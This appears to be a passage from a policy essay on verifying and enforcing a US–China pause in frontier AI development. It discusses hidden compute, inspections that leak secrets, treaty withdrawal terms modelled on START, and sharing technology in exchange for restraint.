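Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because a government cannot prove that it has none. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this asymmetric burden of proof among the main challenges of monitoring an AI agreement.

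Research leaves even less evidence than a hidden data centre. Scher cites a study which found that researchers could have developed about half of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. By comparison, the American licensing rule of November allows Chinese companies to rent about 750. No known method could find every cluster of eight chips in the world. But ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large one, so a secret project would eventually need more computing power, which would make it easier to find.

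The people working on a secret project could also expose it. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, and he expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the best way to find hidden work. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any people. Plan A's pause begins after AI has reached that level.

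Short-notice inspections could deter some cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a member demand one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. That might mean it deters violations, or that governments are reluctant to make such a serious accusation and would be just as reluctant in an AI agreement.

### What if inspectors learn too much?

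*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two countries cannot make a deal.

They illustrate this with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never convinced Washington that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared they would expose weaknesses, but the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through ordinary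 espionage.

Coe and Vaynman also model this dilemma. Deals fail in their model because inspectors learn more than whether a country is arming. If inspectors learned only that, the two sides could always find a level of monitoring that supported a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The three sets of cases they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. They chose those cases themselves, and governments had other reasons to refuse many of the proposals, but the documents show officials worrying about what else inspectors would learn.

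Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of inspectors as negligible and study the secrets that inspections reveal, while Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses and, as he acknowledges, leaves out the secrets. A pause is harder to sustain when both are taken into account, because monitoring has to become more intensive as the response window shrinks. If Beijing would tolerate no more monitoring than Gan's example requires at month 12, the pause would end then, even if monitoring used no resources.

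Inspections of an AI data centre could reveal a great deal. The same chips might serve both a bank and an intelligence agency, and an inspector who copied a model could save a rival months of work. A list of declared data centres would also show a country considering sabotage where to strike. Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse in closed states and at military sites, which suggests that China would find inspections more threatening than the United States would. American companies would still object to showing their most valuable secrets to officials who might pass them to a competitor.

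Scher describes automated inspection, in which software would read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether the code breaks the rules. Both governments would have to trust that the software had checked all the code and that nobody had tampered with it. This takes more research than counting chips, but it could do more to sustain a long pause, because inspectors could check compliance more thoroughly without learning more about anything else.

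Political changes can also make governments more willing to accept inspections. According to the description of Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control, a leadership change or social unrest can lead rivals to an agreement. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Washington and Beijing fit the second group better, so a new leader in either country might be an opportunity as well as a danger.

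### How should a pause end?

A government will join a pause more readily if it knows how to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit the computing power used to train AI. He compares it with START, the 1991 treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, and with its successor, New START.

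| Agreement | Initial length | Extension | Notice for early withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| START (1991) | 15 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| New START (2010) | 10 years | Up to 5 years | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years | 2 years | 4 months |

A country could leave early under any of these only by citing extraordinary events. Finke chose a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long. He wanted members to have time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly bought enough chips to catch up. The United States and China already have large data centres, so notice would protect them from each other only if the departing country kept to its limits for the full four months.

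New START shows how little a notice period can matter. The United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. Two years later, Russia suspended its participation and accused the United States of violations. Because Russia did not formally withdraw, the treaty's three-month notice requirement never applied, and inspections did not resume before the treaty expired. An AI agreement could avoid this by treating a refusal to admit inspectors as notice of withdrawal.

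Finke's five-year term has the same problem as Plan A's pause, since the response window could become too short well before the term ends. A known end date also encourages companies to prepare much larger training runs for the day the limit expires. But in Gan's game, an approaching end date makes a breakout less attractive, because the other country will soon restart anyway. The cheater might still begin the next race with an advantage, which his game doesn't include.

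None of the treaties Finke surveyed includes a test for whether its purpose has been achieved. An AI pause would need one, because both countries would give up benefits until it ended. Finke proposes a new organisation that would spend the agreement's five years working out conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

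He considers some simpler tests and finds problems with each. A council of scientists could decide when AI was safe enough, but governments might not accept its judgement. Years without serious accidents would prove little about the safety of more powerful systems, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident deliberately. Deferring the decision is reasonable when nobody knows the answer, but the hardest negotiation would then take place just as the agreement was about to expire.

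*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has a similar gap and is only half of a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would monitor computing power but has no procedures for making decisions. Those procedures would matter most in 2040, when someone would have to decide whether restarting was safe.

### Could the United States buy restraint with technology?

The leader could also give the follower a reason to stay in the agreement by sharing some of its technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary GovAI paper, takes this idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

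In their model, two states accumulate knowledge through research, which sometimes causes accidents that harm both. The first to reach transformative AI wins a large prize, but neither knows how much knowledge that requires. Under a sharing agreement, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both race.

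Paying the follower to stop would not work as well as sharing technology with it. The leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead for the follower to catch up, and the follower would foresee this. If the leader paid everything at the start, the follower could take the money and race. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

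When the stakes are high, the agreement may work only if the gap between leader and follower is moderate. In one example, when they are two discoveries apart, the leader is willing to share its discoveries and the follower is willing to stop. If the gap is one discovery, the follower would rather try to win the race. If it is three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager also find that such agreements can survive imperfect monitoring, partly because small-scale cheating by the follower would not threaten the leader much.

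The nuclear precedent is encouraging but disputed. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, although American protection of allies also explains some of that restraint. Critics argue that civilian help made it easier for some states to build weapons. This objection is stronger for AI, because a model that helps Chinese engineers design medicines might also help the Chinese military, whereas a reactor cannot itself be used as a bomb. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

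A more basic problem is that only the follower stops in this model. The leader continues towards transformative AI, and the follower accepts that it will come second. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China will not agree to that, older American models would not be enough to change its mind. The arrangement would also leave the world exposed to accidents caused by the leader, though it would prevent the follower's.

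Sharing capabilities would suit a joint pause even less. Because the leader's position would be frozen, any capabilities it shared would narrow the gap and shorten the time China needed for a breakout. Safety research is better to share because, in Gan's model, it reduces the danger without helping the follower catch up. In the version where both countries continue to the end, the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month American pause falls from 94 to 47 percent if China adopts half of what American safety researchers learn. The two governments would still have to withhold safety techniques that also make AI more capable.
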